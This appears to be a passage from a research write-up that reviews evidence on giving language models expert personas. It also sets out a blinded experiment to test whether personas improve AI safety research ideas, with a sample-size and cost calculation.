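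All the versions found 94% to 97% of the problems Kassis had planted in engineering tasks. The agent without a persona was already near the maximum, so the test couldn't have detected much improvement. The personas did cause one kind of error. When Kassis asked about obscure positions the experts had taken, agents with a one-line persona or a profile from memory misstated the documented position in 1 to 4 of 20 answers, while the agent with no persona never did. A model that answers as a named alignment researcher could likewise misattribute views to that person.

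Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Persona Debate System for Automated Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, varied personas and debate separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed solutions to 30 battery-materials problems after reading summaries of earlier papers. An LLM judge then scored the proposals out of 20:

| Method | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 6.90 | 9.00 |
| Debate | 12.67 | 13.27 |

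Debate added much more than the persona, which added 2.1 points to a single answer but only 0.6 to a debate. The debates also used more computation, and the judge was the same model that had written the proposals. The personas contained research guidance, because the system built them from keywords and problem-solving methods it found in the papers. A model with neither the papers nor a persona scored 8.93, almost the same as a single answer with both. These results justify testing personas on safety research, but the outcome can't be predicted from them.

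A direct test would need at least four versions of the prompt:

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| No persona | A plain request for a safety research idea |
| Expert persona | A sentence that makes the model an experienced safety researcher |
| Critic persona | A sentence that makes it a hostile reviewer when it checks its draft |
| Assigned direction | A vague starting point and no role |

In every version, the same model would write a draft, list the draft's most serious weaknesses and revise it once. Otherwise the critic would get an extra round of review, which might account for the improvement. Every version would also have the same total computing budget, including any hidden reasoning. The directions could resemble the deliberately vague hints that Anthropic gave its agents in April.

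All four versions should have the same reading material, because a literature survey may have made assigned directions less useful in the August study. The no-persona prompt should include a neutral sentence of roughly the same length as the role description, because Hu and colleagues' results suggest that some of a role's effect may come from the extra text.

Experts who had done well at finding planted errors would then judge whether each idea was sound, without knowing which prompt had produced it. They should score the ideas independently, discuss disagreements and score them again, since in TASTE, discussion made judgments more consistent. A separate search would establish which sound ideas were new. The team should also count how many different sound ideas each version produced, treating variations on the same experiment as one idea.

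### How many ideas the experiment needs

Suppose 20% of ideas are sound without a persona, and the team wants to detect a rise to 30%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of ideas needed for each version:

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.3 and p̄ is their average, 0.25. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, z₂ is 0.84. Then

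n = [1.96 × 0.612 + 0.84 × 0.608]² / 0.1² ≈ 293

Four versions would need about 1,172 ideas. If two experts each spent half an hour on every idea, the reviews would take 1,172 hours. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic's human researchers earned in the August study, they would cost about $176,000, so expert time would probably be the main expense.

Several complications would raise the number:

| Situation | Ideas per version |
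|---|---|
| One comparison, 20% against 30% | 293 |
| Three comparisons with the baseline, corrected for multiple testing | 391 |
| One comparison, 20% against 25% | 1,094 |
| One comparison, 20% against 30%, with unreliable reviewers | 1,376 |

The last row assumes that reviewers approve 70% of sound ideas and 20% of unsound ones. They would then approve 30% of the baseline ideas and 35% of the others, so a real difference of ten points would look like five. Choosing better reviewers could therefore save more money than generating ideas more cheaply.

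The calculation also treats every idea as independent, but Kassis warns that repeated answers to the same task are not. Several ideas from one conversation may all contain the same mistake, so each idea should come from a separate conversation. Every version should cover the same topics.

If 20% of ideas were sound both with and without the persona, 293 ideas per version would give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 6.5 percentage points on either side of zero. If the reviewers were reliable, that would rule out a ten-point gain from the persona for that model and prompt, but not a five-point gain.
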